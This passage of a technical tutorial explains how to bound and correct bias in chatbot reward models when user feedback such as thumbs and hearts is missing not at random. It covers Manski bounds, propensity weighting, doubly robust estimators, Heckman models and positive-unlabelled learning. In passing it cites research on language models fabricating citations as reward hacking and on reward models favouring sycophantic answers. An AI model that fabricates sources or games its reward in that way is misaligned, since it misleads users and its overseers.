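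The log gives every term except $P(Y=1\mid R=0)$, the share of silent users who were satisfied. Overall satisfaction could therefore be anywhere from $0.4\times0.02=0.8\%$, if none of them were satisfied, to $0.8\%+98\%=98.8\%$, if all of them were. The width of this interval is the share of users who stayed silent, so more data with the same feedback rate won't narrow it.

Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, apply these bounds to a US election poll with a response rate of about 1.4%. Among 1,532 respondents, support for Donald Trump was 54.4% of the two-candidate vote, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. With no assumptions about the people who didn't respond, the estimate becomes 50.1% with a margin of 49.3 points. (This "total margin" is the square root of the largest possible mean squared error, so it isn't a 95%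 interval.)

Worst-case bounds this wide are seldom useful alone, but they show how much any narrower answer depends on assumptions. Different assumptions give the following results for the 1,000 conversations.

| Assumption | Overall satisfaction |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8% to 98.8% |
| Silent users are at least as satisfied as clickers | 40% to 98.8% |
| Between 30% and 90% of silent users are satisfied | 30.2% to 89% |
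| Silent users are within 20 points of clickers | 20.4% to 59.6% |
| $k$ is between 1 and 6 | 40% to 80% |
| Silent users are as satisfied as clickers | 40% |

Stronger assumptions give sharper but less credible conclusions, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. Any limit placed on the difference between the observed and missing averages therefore has to be justified. *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) shows how to justify one for a random sample, where the sampling design gives the probability that the sampled and unsampled averages lie within a given distance of each other. Users choose whether to click, so this probability can't be calculated for their feedback, and the limit has to be based on other evidence.

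Weighting by topic doesn't narrow the worst-case bounds. If the developer splits the 1,000 conversations into topics, calculates the bounds for each and combines them by weight, the result is still 0.8% to 98.8%. Dominitz and Manski show that background information helps only if it supports tighter assumptions about some groups of people who gave no feedback.

A variable that affects clicking but not satisfaction can also help bound satisfaction. Suppose a random half of users see a more prominent feedback button. In that half, 35% of users click thumbs-up, 15% click thumbs-down and 50% stay silent, so satisfaction is between 35% and 85%. If the button doesn't affect satisfaction, the same range applies to the other half. Unlike missing at random, this assumption can be refuted. If another version of the button gave a range of 88% to 95%, no single satisfaction rate would fit both ranges,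 so the assumption would be wrong.

### Varying the click ratio

Limits on $k$ are often the easiest to discuss, because they concern people's behaviour with a particular button. If $p$ is the positive share of the thumbs, each thumbs-up represents $k$ times as many users as each thumbs-down, so

$$q=\frac{kp}{kp+1-p}.$$

With $p=0.4$, satisfaction is 40% at $k=1$, 67% at $k=3$ and 80% at $k=6$. The ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up is not an estimate of $k$, because in the example that ratio is 1.5 under both the explanation with $k=1$ and the one with $k=6$.

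The formula also gives the value of $k$ at which a conclusion changes. *Bounding Bias Due to Selection* (2018) recommends a similar calculation in epidemiology, where researchers can report the weakest selection that would explain away an effect. If a company requires 70% satisfaction before it releases a chatbot, the tipping point is

$$k=\frac{0.7/0.3}{0.4/0.6}=3.5.$$

The company then only has to decide whether dissatisfied users are more than 3.5 times as likely to click, which is easier than finding the exact ratio. Morandi and Viswanathan report a range of 1.5 to 6 from industry surveys, which would put satisfaction between 50% and 80% and not settle the release decision. Even that range may not apply to every kind of feedback, since the ratio appeared much higher in WildChat's follow-up messages.

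Sampling noise adds to this uncertainty. With only 20 clicks, the 95% confidence interval for $p$ is about 22% to 61%, so at $k=3$ satisfaction could be anywhere from 46% to 83%. More clicks would narrow that range, but they wouldn't reduce the spread from 50% to 80% that comes from not knowing $k$.

The formula assumes that all satisfied users click at one rate and all dissatisfied users at another. In *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean*, Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta (2017) describe Aronow and Lee's more general method, which only limits the ratio between the highest and lowest propensities. They applied it to the test scores of 847 Aymara students in Chile. The observed average was 502, and with a maximum ratio of 9, the true average could be from 410 to 591. Assuming a symmetric distribution of scores narrowed this range to 426 to 578. The method also suits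 ratings out of 100, but assumptions about the distribution's shape are harder to justify for thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback.

### Retraining a reward model

A reward model can rank answers correctly even if $k$ is unknown, as long as $k$ is the same for all answers to a prompt. The sensitivity analysis should therefore vary $k$ between types of answer. The developer sorts answers into types that might affect clicking, such as warm, plain and refusal, and chooses a plausible range of $k$ for each. The developer then retrains the model at several combinations of these values, counting each thumbs-up $k$ times. This adds $\log k$ to each type's log-odds score, which cancels the shift caused by unequal clicking.

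Suppose the thumbs for three answers to the same prompt are 60% positive for a warm answer, 40% for a plain one and 15% for a refusal. If $k$ can be anywhere from 1.5 to 6 for each type, the results include these:

| $k$ for warm, plain, refusal | Warm | Plain | Refusal | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3 | 82% | 67% | 35% | Warm, plain, refusal |
| 3, 6, 3 | 82% | 80% | 35% | Warm, plain, refusal |
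| 1.5, 6, 3 | 69% | 80% | 35% | Plain, warm, refusal |
| 3, 1.5, 6 | 82% | 50% | 51% | Warm, refusal, plain |

The warm answer beats the refusal at every allowed combination of $k$ values, but the order of the other two pairs can reverse. The highest and lowest values of $k$ differ by a factor of 4, so a lead of more than $\log 4$, or 1.39 on the log-odds scale, cannot reverse. That is a large lead, equivalent to 80% positive thumbs against 50%. If the developer has reason to believe the $k$ values differ by at most a factor of 2, a lead of 0.69 is enough.

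Four types with three values each give 81 combinations, and training a reward model for each would take a lot of compute. The developer can instead screen them by adding $\log k$ to the existing scores, then retrain only where an order changes. This shortcut is exact if the reward model can learn a separate level for each type. But what a model learns about one type can affect its scores for others, so retraining may also change orders that the shortcut did not change. Since training pushes the language model towards the highest-scoring answers, the most useful summary is the share of prompts whose top answer changes.

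The same method works for comparisons. If $a$ beats $b$ by 60 votes to 40, more people actually prefer $b$ when those who prefer $a$ are over 1.5 times as likely to vote as those who prefer $b$. For hearts, where silence counts as "no", the developer has to vary the assumed click rate of satisfied users. In the earlier example, the farewell's heart rate was about three times the factual answer's, so the factual answer pleases a larger share of users if those who like the farewell are more than about three times as likely to click as those who like the factual answer.

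*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) describes a similar problem in reward learning generally, where the data often fit more than one reward function. Researchers usually collect more feedback or add assumptions, but more feedback may be unavailable and the assumptions may be too strong. In that case, a developer can train several reward models, each with a different plausible value of $k$, and rely only on the rankings they share.

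### Reporting a result that reverses

The developer should choose the range of $k$ before seeing which conclusions survive, or it will be tempting to stop just short of a value that reverses one. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) is a good example of committing to a check in advance. Its main analysis excluded 355 of 43,200 language model outputs because nobody could verify any of the sources they cited. Before the final analysis, the researchers also committed to a version that kept those outputs and counted the citations as fabricated, and it led to the same conclusion. They point out that an unnecessary check adds a paragraph, whereas they could not have made up for omitting a necessary one.

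Researchers with many results can count how many remain clear under extreme assumptions about the missing data. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compares how well language models predict people's survey answers when given different information about them. The main analysis found a clear difference in 117 comparisons. In 15 of these, the difference was no longer clear when the researchers let each missing answer be completely right or completely wrong.

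A result that reverses within the plausible range of $k$ is undecided, even if the most likely value favours one side. In Dominitz and Manski's poll, Trump had 54.4% support among respondents. If nonrespondents were up to 10 points less favourable to him, the midpoint estimate is 49.5%, with a total margin of error of 5.1 points, so the poll doesn't show who is ahead. Morandi and Viswanathan similarly advise that if the answer flips as the assumptions vary within plausible limits, thumbs ratings contain too little information to settle the question, whichever correction the developer uses.

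For the warm and plain answers, a report could state: "Warm answers received 60% positive thumbs and plain answers 40%. The order reverses if $k$ for plain answers is more than 2.25 times $k$ for warm ones. We consider ratios of up to 4 plausible, so we cannot tell from these thumbs which answer users prefer." Until there is better evidence, the developer can leave such pairs out of the reward model's training data. A follow-up survey would only need to show whether the ratio is above or below 2.25, which doesn't require a precise estimate of either $k$.

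## Correcting by reweighting and by filling in missing judgments

Bounds show how far off an estimate could be, but correcting it requires stronger assumptions. Developers usually assume that feedback is missing at random, meaning that the recorded facts account for any link between a judgment and its absence. They can then give more weight to judgments from rarely judged kinds of conversation, predict the missing judgments, or do both.

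### Weighting the judgments

Suppose coding makes up 70% of a chatbot's conversations and companionship 30%. Users judge 1% of the coding conversations, calling 90% of those good, and 5% of the companionship conversations, calling 60% of those good. Out of 10,000 conversations, the developer gets 70 labels on coding, 63 of them positive, and 150 on companionship, 90 of them positive. The raw average is 153 out of 220, or about 70%, because two-thirds of the labels come from companionship conversations.

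Inverse propensity weighting counts each coding label 100 times and each companionship label 20 times:

$$\frac{63\times100+90\times20}{10{,}000}=81\%.$$

To train a reward model this way, the developer puts the same weights on the losses. Let $L_i$ be the reward model's loss on item $i$, $e_i$ the item's feedback propensity and $N$ the number of items, judged or not. The weighted loss is

$$\hat L=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{R_i}{e_i}\,L_i .$$

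Unjudged items have $R_i=0$ and drop out, so the developer never needs their losses. The proof that the result is unbiased takes one line. Hold the items and the judgments fixed and let only the feedback indicators vary. If $e_i$ is the true probability that $R_i=1$, then

$$E\!\left[\frac{R_i}{e_i}L_i\right]=\frac{e_i}{e_i}L_i=L_i,$$

and the weighted loss equals, on average, the loss over all $N$ items.

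Dividing by $e_i$ requires overlap, since the weight is undefined for an item with $e_i=0$. For the cancellation to hold, $e_i$ must be the probability of feedback given the item *and its judgment*. A rate estimated from recorded facts is correct only if feedback is missing at random.

Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, note that the proof doesn't require judgments to be missing independently of one another. If several coworkers confer and all skip the same item, the estimate gets noisier but stays right on average. They also show what happens when the developer uses a wrong propensity $\hat e_i$. Item $i$ then counts $e_i/\hat e_i$ times on average instead of once. A developer who believes that users judge 2% of coding conversations, when they really judge 1%, gives each coding label a weight of 50 instead of 100, so coding conversations count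 half as much as they should.

If whether a judgment is missing depends only on the prompt and the answers, a reward model that can represent every preference learns the right scores without weights. Weights help when the model cannot fit all the preferences at once. In the earlier three-answer example, raters skipped two in three of the A–B comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry fit put B first. Giving each remaining A–B comparison a weight of 3 restores the original mix and puts A first again.

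Weights also help when the gaps depend on something the developer has recorded but not given to the reward model. In the earlier example of users who want short or long answers, weighting by group restores the true majority. A reward model given only the text could not do this by itself, however flexible it was.

### What the weights cost

Unequal weights make an estimate noisier, because a few labels decide most of it. A common rule of thumb converts weighted labels into an equivalent number of equally weighted ones:

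$$\frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2}=\frac{10{,}000^2}{70\times100^2+150\times20^2}\approx132 .$$

The 220 labels carry about as much information as 132 equally weighted labels. The rule slightly underestimates the information here because most of the weight falls on coding, where users mostly agree. If users judged only 0.1% of coding conversations, the developer would have seven coding labels with a weight of 1,000 each, and all 157 labels together would be equivalent to about 14 equally weighted ones.

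The formula for $\hat L$ has another source of noise that is easier to remove. Suppose that by luck 80 coding labels arrive instead of 70, and 72 of them are positive. The weighted count of positives is then 9,000, and dividing by 10,000 gives 90%. *Self-normalised* weighting instead divides by the sum of the weights, which is now 11,000, and gives 82%. Over many such samples, the standard error is about 8 points with the original formula and about 3 with self-normalising. Schnabel and colleagues note that self-normalising introduces a small bias, and that it doesn't change which model has the lowest loss, because the divisor is the same for every model. Self-normalising therefore matters for measuring satisfaction or comparing a reward model with a fixed standard, but much less for training.

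*Clipping* puts a ceiling on the weights. With a ceiling of 50 and self-normalisation, the labels in the example give about as much precision as 180 equally weighted labels, but the estimate falls from 81% to 76%. That shift outweighs the gain in precision here, though clipping can be worthwhile when a few labels have enormous weights. Clipping has the effect of overstating the smallest propensities, and Schnabel and colleagues' error bound suggests doing this whenever it removes more noise than it adds bias.

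Hearts and copies need clipping more than most other feedback does. *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* (Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues, 2019) derives an unbiased loss for clicks. Applied to hearts, the loss divides each heart by $r_1$, the share of satisfied users who leave one. If $r_1$ is one in a thousand, an answer with a heart counts as 1,000 satisfied users and *minus* 999 dissatisfied ones, while an answer without a heart counts as one dissatisfied user. The total is right on average, but each heart changes it sharply. Saito and colleagues show that the variance can be large and propose a clipped version.

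### Filling in the missing judgments

The alternative to weighting is *imputation*, predicting each missing judgment and then treating the table as complete. The developer fits a model to the judged conversations and applies it to all of them. In the example, the model would predict 90% for coding and 60% for companionship, and its average prediction over the 10,000 conversations would again be 81%.

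Training a reward model on judgments it filled in itself would achieve nothing. The predictions have to come from a source that has more information. This could be a model that also uses data on what happened after the answer, such as whether the user rephrased the question. It could also be an AI judge, a language model that the developer prompts to assess answers.

An AI judge can rate every conversation, but it doesn't always agree with users. Suppose it passes 90% of the coding conversations, as users would, but also 80% of the companionship ones, where users would pass 60%. The filled-in average is then 87%. More conversations wouldn't reduce this error, because the judge would make the same mistake on them.

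### Combining the two

The *doubly robust* estimator starts from the predictions and uses the real judgments to correct them. With $m_i$ as the predicted judgment for item $i$,

$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[m_i+\frac{R_i}{e_i}\,(Y_i-m_i)\right].$$

For training, the developer replaces $Y_i$ with the loss $L_i$ and $m_i$ with a prediction of that loss.

In the example, the judge's average is 87%, but its scores on companionship are 20 points too high compared with the 150 labels on that topic. Each label represents 20 conversations, so the correction is $150\times20\times(-0.2)=-600$ out of 10,000, or −6 points, which brings the estimate back to 81%.

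To see why one correct part is enough, let $\hat e_i$ be the propensity the developer uses and $e_i$ the true one. If feedback is missing at random, and $\mu_i$ is the true average judgment for items like $i$, the expected error is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{e_i}{\hat e_i}-1\right)(\mu_i-m_i).$$

The product is zero if either the propensities are correct, which makes the first bracket zero, or the predictions are accurate, which makes the second zero. In practice neither is ever exactly right, but the method is still attractive because two small errors multiply into a smaller one. An accurate judge also reduces the noise, because the large weights then multiply small differences.

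Two large errors can do more harm together than apart. Suppose the developer wrongly applies coding's 1% feedback rate to companionship as well.

| | Correct propensities | 1% assumed for both topics |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate judge | 81% | 81% |
| Judge too generous on companionship | 81% | 57% |

The 57% estimate is further from the truth than the generous judge's estimate alone (87%) or the raw average (70%). Each companionship label now has a weight of 100 instead of 20, so the developer subtracts the judge's error five times. If the developer had assumed 10% instead, the correction would have been half the correct size and the estimate would have been 84%.

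### The evidence from recommender systems

Recommender systems researchers have worked on this problem for about twenty years. People choose which songs and films to rate, and a recommender trained on those ratings has to predict the ratings they didn't give. The field also has test data in which people rated items chosen at random, which language model research mostly lacks.

*Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) reports on the first such study, which ran on Yahoo's LaunchCast radio service in August and September 2006. Users rated ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000, and the researchers compared these ratings with those the same users had given during normal listening. 65% of users said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it.

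The researchers used data from 400 of the users to estimate how likely a rating was to be present, given the number of stars the user would award.

| Stars | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rating is in the log | 1.4% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 6.3% | 22.5% |

A five-star opinion was 16 times as likely to appear as a one-star opinion, whereas feedback to chatbots usually tilts towards complaints. Listeners could steer the station towards music they liked, so they would have heard fewer songs they hated. Reluctance to rate bad songs is probably not the main reason for the gap, since 78% of users in the survey said they rated songs they hated "very often", against 37% for songs they felt neutral about.

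A model that ignored the missing ratings was off by an average of 1.21 stars on the randomly chosen songs. The same kind of model was off by 0.71 when the researchers built in the five probabilities above. When the model had to learn the probabilities itself, with the right values as a hint, it did better than the one that ignored missing ratings, but its error was still far above 0.71. It tended to treat almost every missing rating as two stars. Marlin and Zemel (2009), in *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data*, found that models that accounted for which ratings were missing also ranked randomly chosen songs better than standard methods did.

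Schnabel and colleagues used weights instead of these models. They tested the method on the Yahoo data and on a new dataset, for which 290 online workers each shopped for a coat, then rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 chosen at random. The table gives the mean squared error on the randomly chosen items.

| Data | What the propensities depended on | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|---|
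| Yahoo songs | The rating itself | 1.89 | 0.99 |
| Coats | Recorded facts about shoppers and coats | 1.20 | 1.09 |

The error fell by 48% for songs and by 9% for coats. For the songs, the researchers could let the propensity depend on the rating because they set aside 5% of the random ratings, about 2,700, to learn how common each star value was. For the coats, they used only facts such as the shopper's age group and whether the shop had promoted the coat. The datasets differ in many other ways, so the comparison isn't clean. Still, the song result is the famous one in this literature, while a developer who has only a log is in the position the researchers were in with the coats.

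The same paper shows how badly missing ratings can distort an evaluation. In a simulation with film ratings, the researchers made two sets of predictions by corrupting the true ratings. One changed some one-star ratings to five stars, and the other changed the same number of four-star ratings to five. Across all ratings, the first set had the larger average error, 0.102 stars against 0.026. On the ratings that simulated users chose to leave, its error appeared much smaller, 0.011 against 0.173, because users seldom rated the films they would give one star. Weighting with the known propensities recovered both true values. Held-out feedback can similarly make a reward model look more accurate than it is if people rarely rate the answers it misjudges.

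Later work is less favorable to reweighting. Saito (2019), in *Asymmetric Tri-training for Debiasing Missing-Not-At-Random Explicit Feedback*, argues that estimating propensities correctly is almost impossible in a real system, and finds that results depend heavily on the choice of propensity model. He instead imputes ratings without propensities, using two predictors to generate the ratings that a third learns from.

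Ren, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Unbiased Pairwise Learning from Implicit Feedback for Recommender Systems*, compared methods by how well they ranked the randomly chosen items. They converted star ratings into likes and based each item's propensity on its popularity. Higher scores are better.

| Method | Yahoo songs | Coats |
|---|---|---|
| Single items, all likes weighted equally | 0.083 | 0.103 |
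| Single items, propensity weights | 0.086 | 0.105 |
| Pairs, no propensity weights | 0.091 | 0.100 |
| Pairs, propensity weights, clipped | 0.094 | 0.107 |
| Pairs, propensity weights, unclipped | 0.091 | 0.106 |
| Ren and colleagues' lower-variance method | 0.097 | 0.107 |

For songs, switching from single items to pairs helped more than adding weights. Without clipping, the weighted pairs did no better than the unweighted ones. For coats, adding weights helped more than switching to pairs. Schnabel and colleagues halved the error with a random sample, a far larger gain than any of these.

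Xiao, Chen and Wang (2023), in *Reconsidering Learning Objectives in Unbiased Recommendation with Unobserved Confounders*, write that weighting and doubly robust methods perform poorly compared with newer ones. They object that both assume no unrecorded factor affects both preference and feedback, which nobody can check from the log. A shopper's finances, for instance, influence the feedback but seldom appear in the data. Xiao and colleagues, like Saito, were proposing a rival method, so they had a reason to stress the weaknesses. But they also observe that many of the newer methods train on some randomly collected ratings, which suggests that better data explains part of their advantage.

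### What carries over to language models

The same algebra applies to language models, and large weights cause the same trouble, but the propensities are harder to estimate. A radio service has a fixed catalogue, and each of the 1,000 Yahoo songs already had at least 500 ratings, so a researcher can estimate how often people rate each one. Because a language model writes a new answer each time, the developer has to predict the propensity from features such as topic, length and tone, and assume that answers with the same features receive feedback equally often.

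The reasons ratings are missing also differ. Many songs have no rating because the listener never heard them, and the service's records can show which songs it played. A chatbot's user has normally seen the answer and decided whether to rate it, for reasons that logs don't record.

Unlike the songs in a catalogue, a language model's answers change as the model learns from the reward model, perhaps becoming warmer or longer. Propensities estimated on the old answers may be wrong for the new ones, and weights that restored the old mix of conversations no longer match the answers the reward model has to score. The developer would need to estimate both again after each round of training.

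Giving the propensity model every available feature, including the full text, can do harm, because features that predict clicking but are unrelated to satisfaction only make the weights more uneven. For example, a user's habit of clicking on everything is worth including if such users also have different tastes, but otherwise it adds noise.

### Tests on reward models

Direct tests are recent. Wang and colleagues tested several methods from the recommender literature in their simulation with copied answers. The table gives $R^2$ against the original ratings, where 1 is perfect.

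| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Doubly robust | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Stabilised doubly robust | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.69 |

Basic weighting made the reward model worse on one dataset, hardly changed it on another and improved it slightly on the third. The basic doubly robust method helped on only one. The stabilised version, designed to be less sensitive to small propensities, helped on all three. The test was hard for these methods because the simulated chance of a copy depended on the preference itself, and because the researchers adapted the methods by treating every uncopied answer as bad. A method that modelled why answers went uncopied did better on every dataset.

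Wang, Pan and colleagues, in *CausalRM* (March 2026), deal with wrong feedback and missing feedback together. They weight each label by the inverse of its propensity and replace the ordinary loss with one that allows for errors in the labels. They report gains of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, two safety benchmarks, after training language models with the resulting reward models. (*CausalRM* has a namesake: *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* gives its method the same name, but it tackles reward models that favour long or sycophantic answers, not missing feedback.)

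A standard noise correction shows how such a loss can work. Suppose 5% of users hit the wrong thumb, whichever one they meant to press. Let $\ell_1$ be the loss if the user was satisfied and $\ell_0$ the loss if not. For a recorded thumbs-up, the developer uses

$$\frac{0.95\,\ell_1-0.05\,\ell_0}{0.90},$$

and swaps $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$ for a thumbs-down. Averaged over correct and mistaken clicks, a satisfied user then contributes exactly $\ell_1$. Correcting both problems at once makes sense, because weighting magnifies mistakes. One misclick on a coding answer with a weight of 100 counts as 100 dissatisfied users. But the developer now has to know the error rate as well as the propensity.

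*CausalRM* observes that people give feedback on answers they feel strongly about, and defines the propensity as the chance of feedback for a given answer. Weighting by this propensity corrects for answers that provoke everyone. But if one user loves an answer and clicks, while another is indifferent and doesn't, both users have the same propensity, so the weights don't account for the difference between them.

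### Why recorded facts are not enough

Weighting by propensities estimated from recorded features does not correct for any remaining dependence between whether a judgment is recorded and the judgment itself. For example, the chatbot that satisfies 80% of its users gets only 44% positive thumbs because 1% of satisfied users and 5% of dissatisfied ones click. Overall, 1.8% of its users click, so every label gets the same weight of about 56, and the estimate stays at 44%. The correct weights are the inverses of the two groups' click rates, 100 for a thumbs-up and 20 for a thumbs-down, but the developer can't work those out from the log.

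Splitting the data by topic doesn't solve this, because thumbs-up and thumbs-down still get equal weights within each topic. It can even make the estimate worse. Suppose 70% of conversations are about coding and 30% are companionship, with true satisfaction of 80% and 60%, or 74% overall. Unhappy coders click readily, so only half of the 70 coding labels are positive. People are reluctant to criticise a companion, so 80% of the 150 companionship labels are positive. The raw average of the labels is 70%, which is close to the truth only because the two distortions nearly cancel. Weighting each topic by its share of conversations upsets that balance and lowers the estimate to 59%.

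Imputation from the clicks has the same flaw, since a model trained on people who clicked will predict 44% satisfaction among the silent users too. The doubly robust estimator does not fix this, because both of its guarantees require feedback to be missing at random. Suppose an AI judge correctly estimates satisfaction at 80%. Satisfaction among the users who clicked is 44%, so the estimator subtracts the 36-point difference and lowers the estimate to 44%. A developer with a good AI judge would do better to check it against judgments from a random sample of users than to correct it with the clicks.

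## Correcting by modelling why people give feedback

When unhappy users are more likely to give feedback than happy ones, a developer can't calculate the right weights from the log, because it doesn't record who was unhappy. The developer can instead fit two models together, one of how people judge an answer and one of how they decide whether to give feedback. Answers that received no feedback are then evidence about both models. The effects of the two are hard to separate, so every method below relies on some outside assumption or information.

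### Heckman's selection model

The economist James Heckman developed the best-known version of this approach for problems such as wages, which are recorded only for people who have a job. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, showed how to remove the bias with ordinary regression methods and applied the technique to women's labour supply.

In feedback terms, let $Y$ be a user's rating of answer $a$ to prompt $x$ on a scale from 0 to 100. Heckman's model has one equation for the rating and one for whether the user gives it:

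$$Y=f(x,a)+\varepsilon,\qquad R=1\ \text{ if }\ g(x,a,z)+u>0.$$

Here $f$ is the average rating the answer would get if everyone rated it, and $\varepsilon$ is how far one user's opinion departs from that average. The function $g$ describes how strongly the recorded facts encourage a rating, and $u$ is the user's unrecorded readiness to give one. The extra fact $z$ affects whether people rate but not what they think. Both $\varepsilon$ and $u$ are normally distributed, with standard deviations $\sigma$ and 1 and correlation $\rho$. If $\rho$ is zero, feedback is missing at random. If unhappy users rate more readily, $\rho$ is negative.

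The average rating among people who give one is then

$$E[Y\mid x,a,z,R=1]=f(x,a)+\rho\sigma\,\lambda(g),\qquad \lambda(g)=\frac{\phi(g)}{\Phi(g)},$$

where $\phi$ is the height of the standard normal curve at $g$ and $\Phi$ is the area to its left, which equals the feedback propensity. The ratio $\lambda$ is 1.75 when 10% of users rate and 0.80 when half do, and it approaches zero as everyone does. Heckman's two-step method first estimates the propensity from all the items, rated or not. It then calculates $\lambda$ for each rated item and adds it to the regression as one more variable.

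Suppose a developer shows a random half of users a small rating button and the other half a prominent request to rate. In the first group 10% rate, with an average of 52.5. In the second 50% rate, with an average of 62.0. The developer has two equations,

$$52.5=f+1.75\,\rho\sigma,\qquad 62.0=f+0.80\,\rho\sigma,$$

which give $\rho\sigma=-10$ and an average rating of 70 among all users. A randomly varied button also gives bounds on satisfaction, as in the earlier example. Heckman's assumptions turn those bounds into a single number.

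The developer can partly check the assumptions with a third version of the request. If it gets 25% of users to rate, the model predicts an average of 57.3, and an average of 65 would mean something in the model is wrong. The request also must not change the ratings users would give. A pop-up that irritates people lowers the ratings it collects, and a developer using the model would wrongly attribute the drop to a difference in who rates.

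For thumbs, the same model works with a hidden level of satisfaction that has to pass a threshold before the user's thumb points up.

Economists call $z$ an *instrument*, and they call the rule that it must not affect the outcome an *exclusion restriction*. If no such $z$ exists, $\lambda$ is a nonlinear function of the same features that $f$ uses. We can then tell a selection effect from an ordinary effect of those features only by relying on the assumed normal distribution.

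Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured how much the instrument matters when the outcome model is a neural network. In the simulation, the network had to learn a wavy curve from points with random noise of standard deviation 0.5. The chance that a point entered the training data depended on an unrecorded factor whose correlation with the noise was 0.9. The table gives results for regions where at most 30% of points entered the training data. The intervals should contain 90% of new outcomes.

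| Method | Average error of the curve | New outcomes inside the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | 0.44 | 64% |
| Weighting by the true propensities | 0.68 | 43% |
| Heckman's two steps, with an instrument | 0.00 | 89% |
| Heckman's two steps, no instrument | 0.78 | 40% |

The propensities in the second row were exactly right given the recorded facts, but weighting still did worse than leaving the data unweighted. It gave the most influence to points from rarely sampled regions, where selection had distorted the noise most. Heckman's method corrected very little without an instrument, though ordinary networks did even worse in that version of the simulation, with 29% of outcomes inside their intervals.

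Reward models are also flexible networks, and a flexible outcome network can absorb the selection effect when both equations are fitted at once. In one of Howe's trials, the estimated correlation fell to 0.16 when the true value was 0.8. Holding the correlation at zero for the first 100 of 1,500 training rounds fixed this, provided there was an instrument. The two-step method didn't need the fix, and Howe recommends it as the default.

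He also applied the model to real missing data, the benchmark results that researchers choose not to report. He had no instrument, and in 8 of 13 fits the estimated correlation was exactly 1 or −1, a sign that the data could not determine it.

### Learning from hearts and silence

Heckman's model requires ratings that can be good or bad. Hearts and copies give only positive labels, and learning from such data is called *positive-unlabelled learning*. It has a long history in medicine, where a record can show that a patient has a disease but seldom rules the disease out in undiagnosed patients.

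As with silence coded as "no", the share of answers that get a heart is the product of the share of people who like the answer, $q(x,a)$, and the share of those who act, $r_1(x,a)$. Weng and Engelhard (2026) point out in *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* that the likelihood of the data depends only on this product. Doubling one function and halving the other leaves the fit unchanged, as long as both stay below 1. Swapping the two functions also leaves it unchanged, so the model meant to describe liking can end up describing clicking, and vice versa.

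The usual solution is to assume that $r_1$ is the same for every answer. If one satisfied user in a thousand leaves a heart, an answer with a heart rate of 0.07% pleases 70% of its readers. But under that assumption, ranking answers by their raw heart rates already gives the right order, so a developer who only wants a ranking gains little from the correction.

Other assumptions let $r_1$ vary. *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* (Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues, 2022) proves that if both functions are logistic curves in the recorded features, with different coefficients, unlimited data identifies the two curves but not which is which. The developer has to determine that separately, for instance by assuming that liking depends more strongly on the features than clicking does. The theorem also doesn't cover reward models built from neural networks,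 which aren't restricted to logistic curves.

*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) describes another condition, *local certainty*, which requires that every group of items with the same propensity include some that are certain to be positive. Suppose the developer knows of a warm answer that pleases everyone, and 0.4% of its readers leave a heart. Satisfied readers of warm answers therefore leave hearts at a rate of 0.4%, so a warm farewell with a heart rate of 0.28% pleases 70% of its readers. The developer would need such an answer for each kind of prompt and tone that affects clicking, and these would be hard to find in creative writing or advice.

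A joint model can be much less accurate without such information. Weng and Engelhard simulated patients with four features, two that determined whether they had a condition and two that determined how soon a doctor diagnosed it. They measured how often a model ranked a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, where guessing gives 50%. A model trained on the true conditions scored 90%, as did a joint model when the researchers specified which two features affected diagnosis. When both halves of the joint model could use all four features, the score fell to 57%, below the 81% from treating every undiagnosed patient as healthy.

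In one variant, no feature affected how soon patients were diagnosed. The naive method scored 90%, while the unrestricted joint model scored 24%. The joint model ranked patients largely backwards because its half meant to describe diagnosis had learned which patients were ill.

### ImplicitRM

Wang and colleagues presented ImplicitRM, a positive-unlabelled method for reward models, at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. It sorts answers into four hidden groups by whether the user liked the answer and whether the user was inclined to act.

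| Group | Liked the answer | Disposed to act | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Copy |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | Nothing |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | Nothing |
| Negative and passive | No | No | Nothing |

Two small networks sit on top of a frozen language model. One estimates $p$, the chance that the user likes the answer, and the other estimates $e$, the chance that the user is disposed to act. A copied answer belongs to the first group for certain. For an uncopied answer, the method uses the current estimates to work out the chance of each remaining group. Leaving out a small constant that keeps the calculation stable, the chance that a silent user liked the answer is

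$$w=\frac{p(1-e)}{1-pe}.$$

If $p=0.7$ and $e=0.2$, then $w$ is 65%. The preference network's loss treats the answer as 65% good and 35% bad:

$$-\big[w\log p+(1-w)\log(1-p)\big].$$

For a copied answer, $w$ is 1. The propensity network's loss has the same form but replaces $w$ with the probability that the user was disposed to act, which is 7% for this uncopied answer. After each update to the networks, the method recalculates the groups for the next batch of answers.

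Wang and colleagues prove that if the group probabilities are correct, this loss equals, on average, the ideal loss they would compute from everyone's true preferences. The proof is sound, but its condition is hard to meet, because correct group probabilities require the correct $p$ and $e$, and the data determine only their product.

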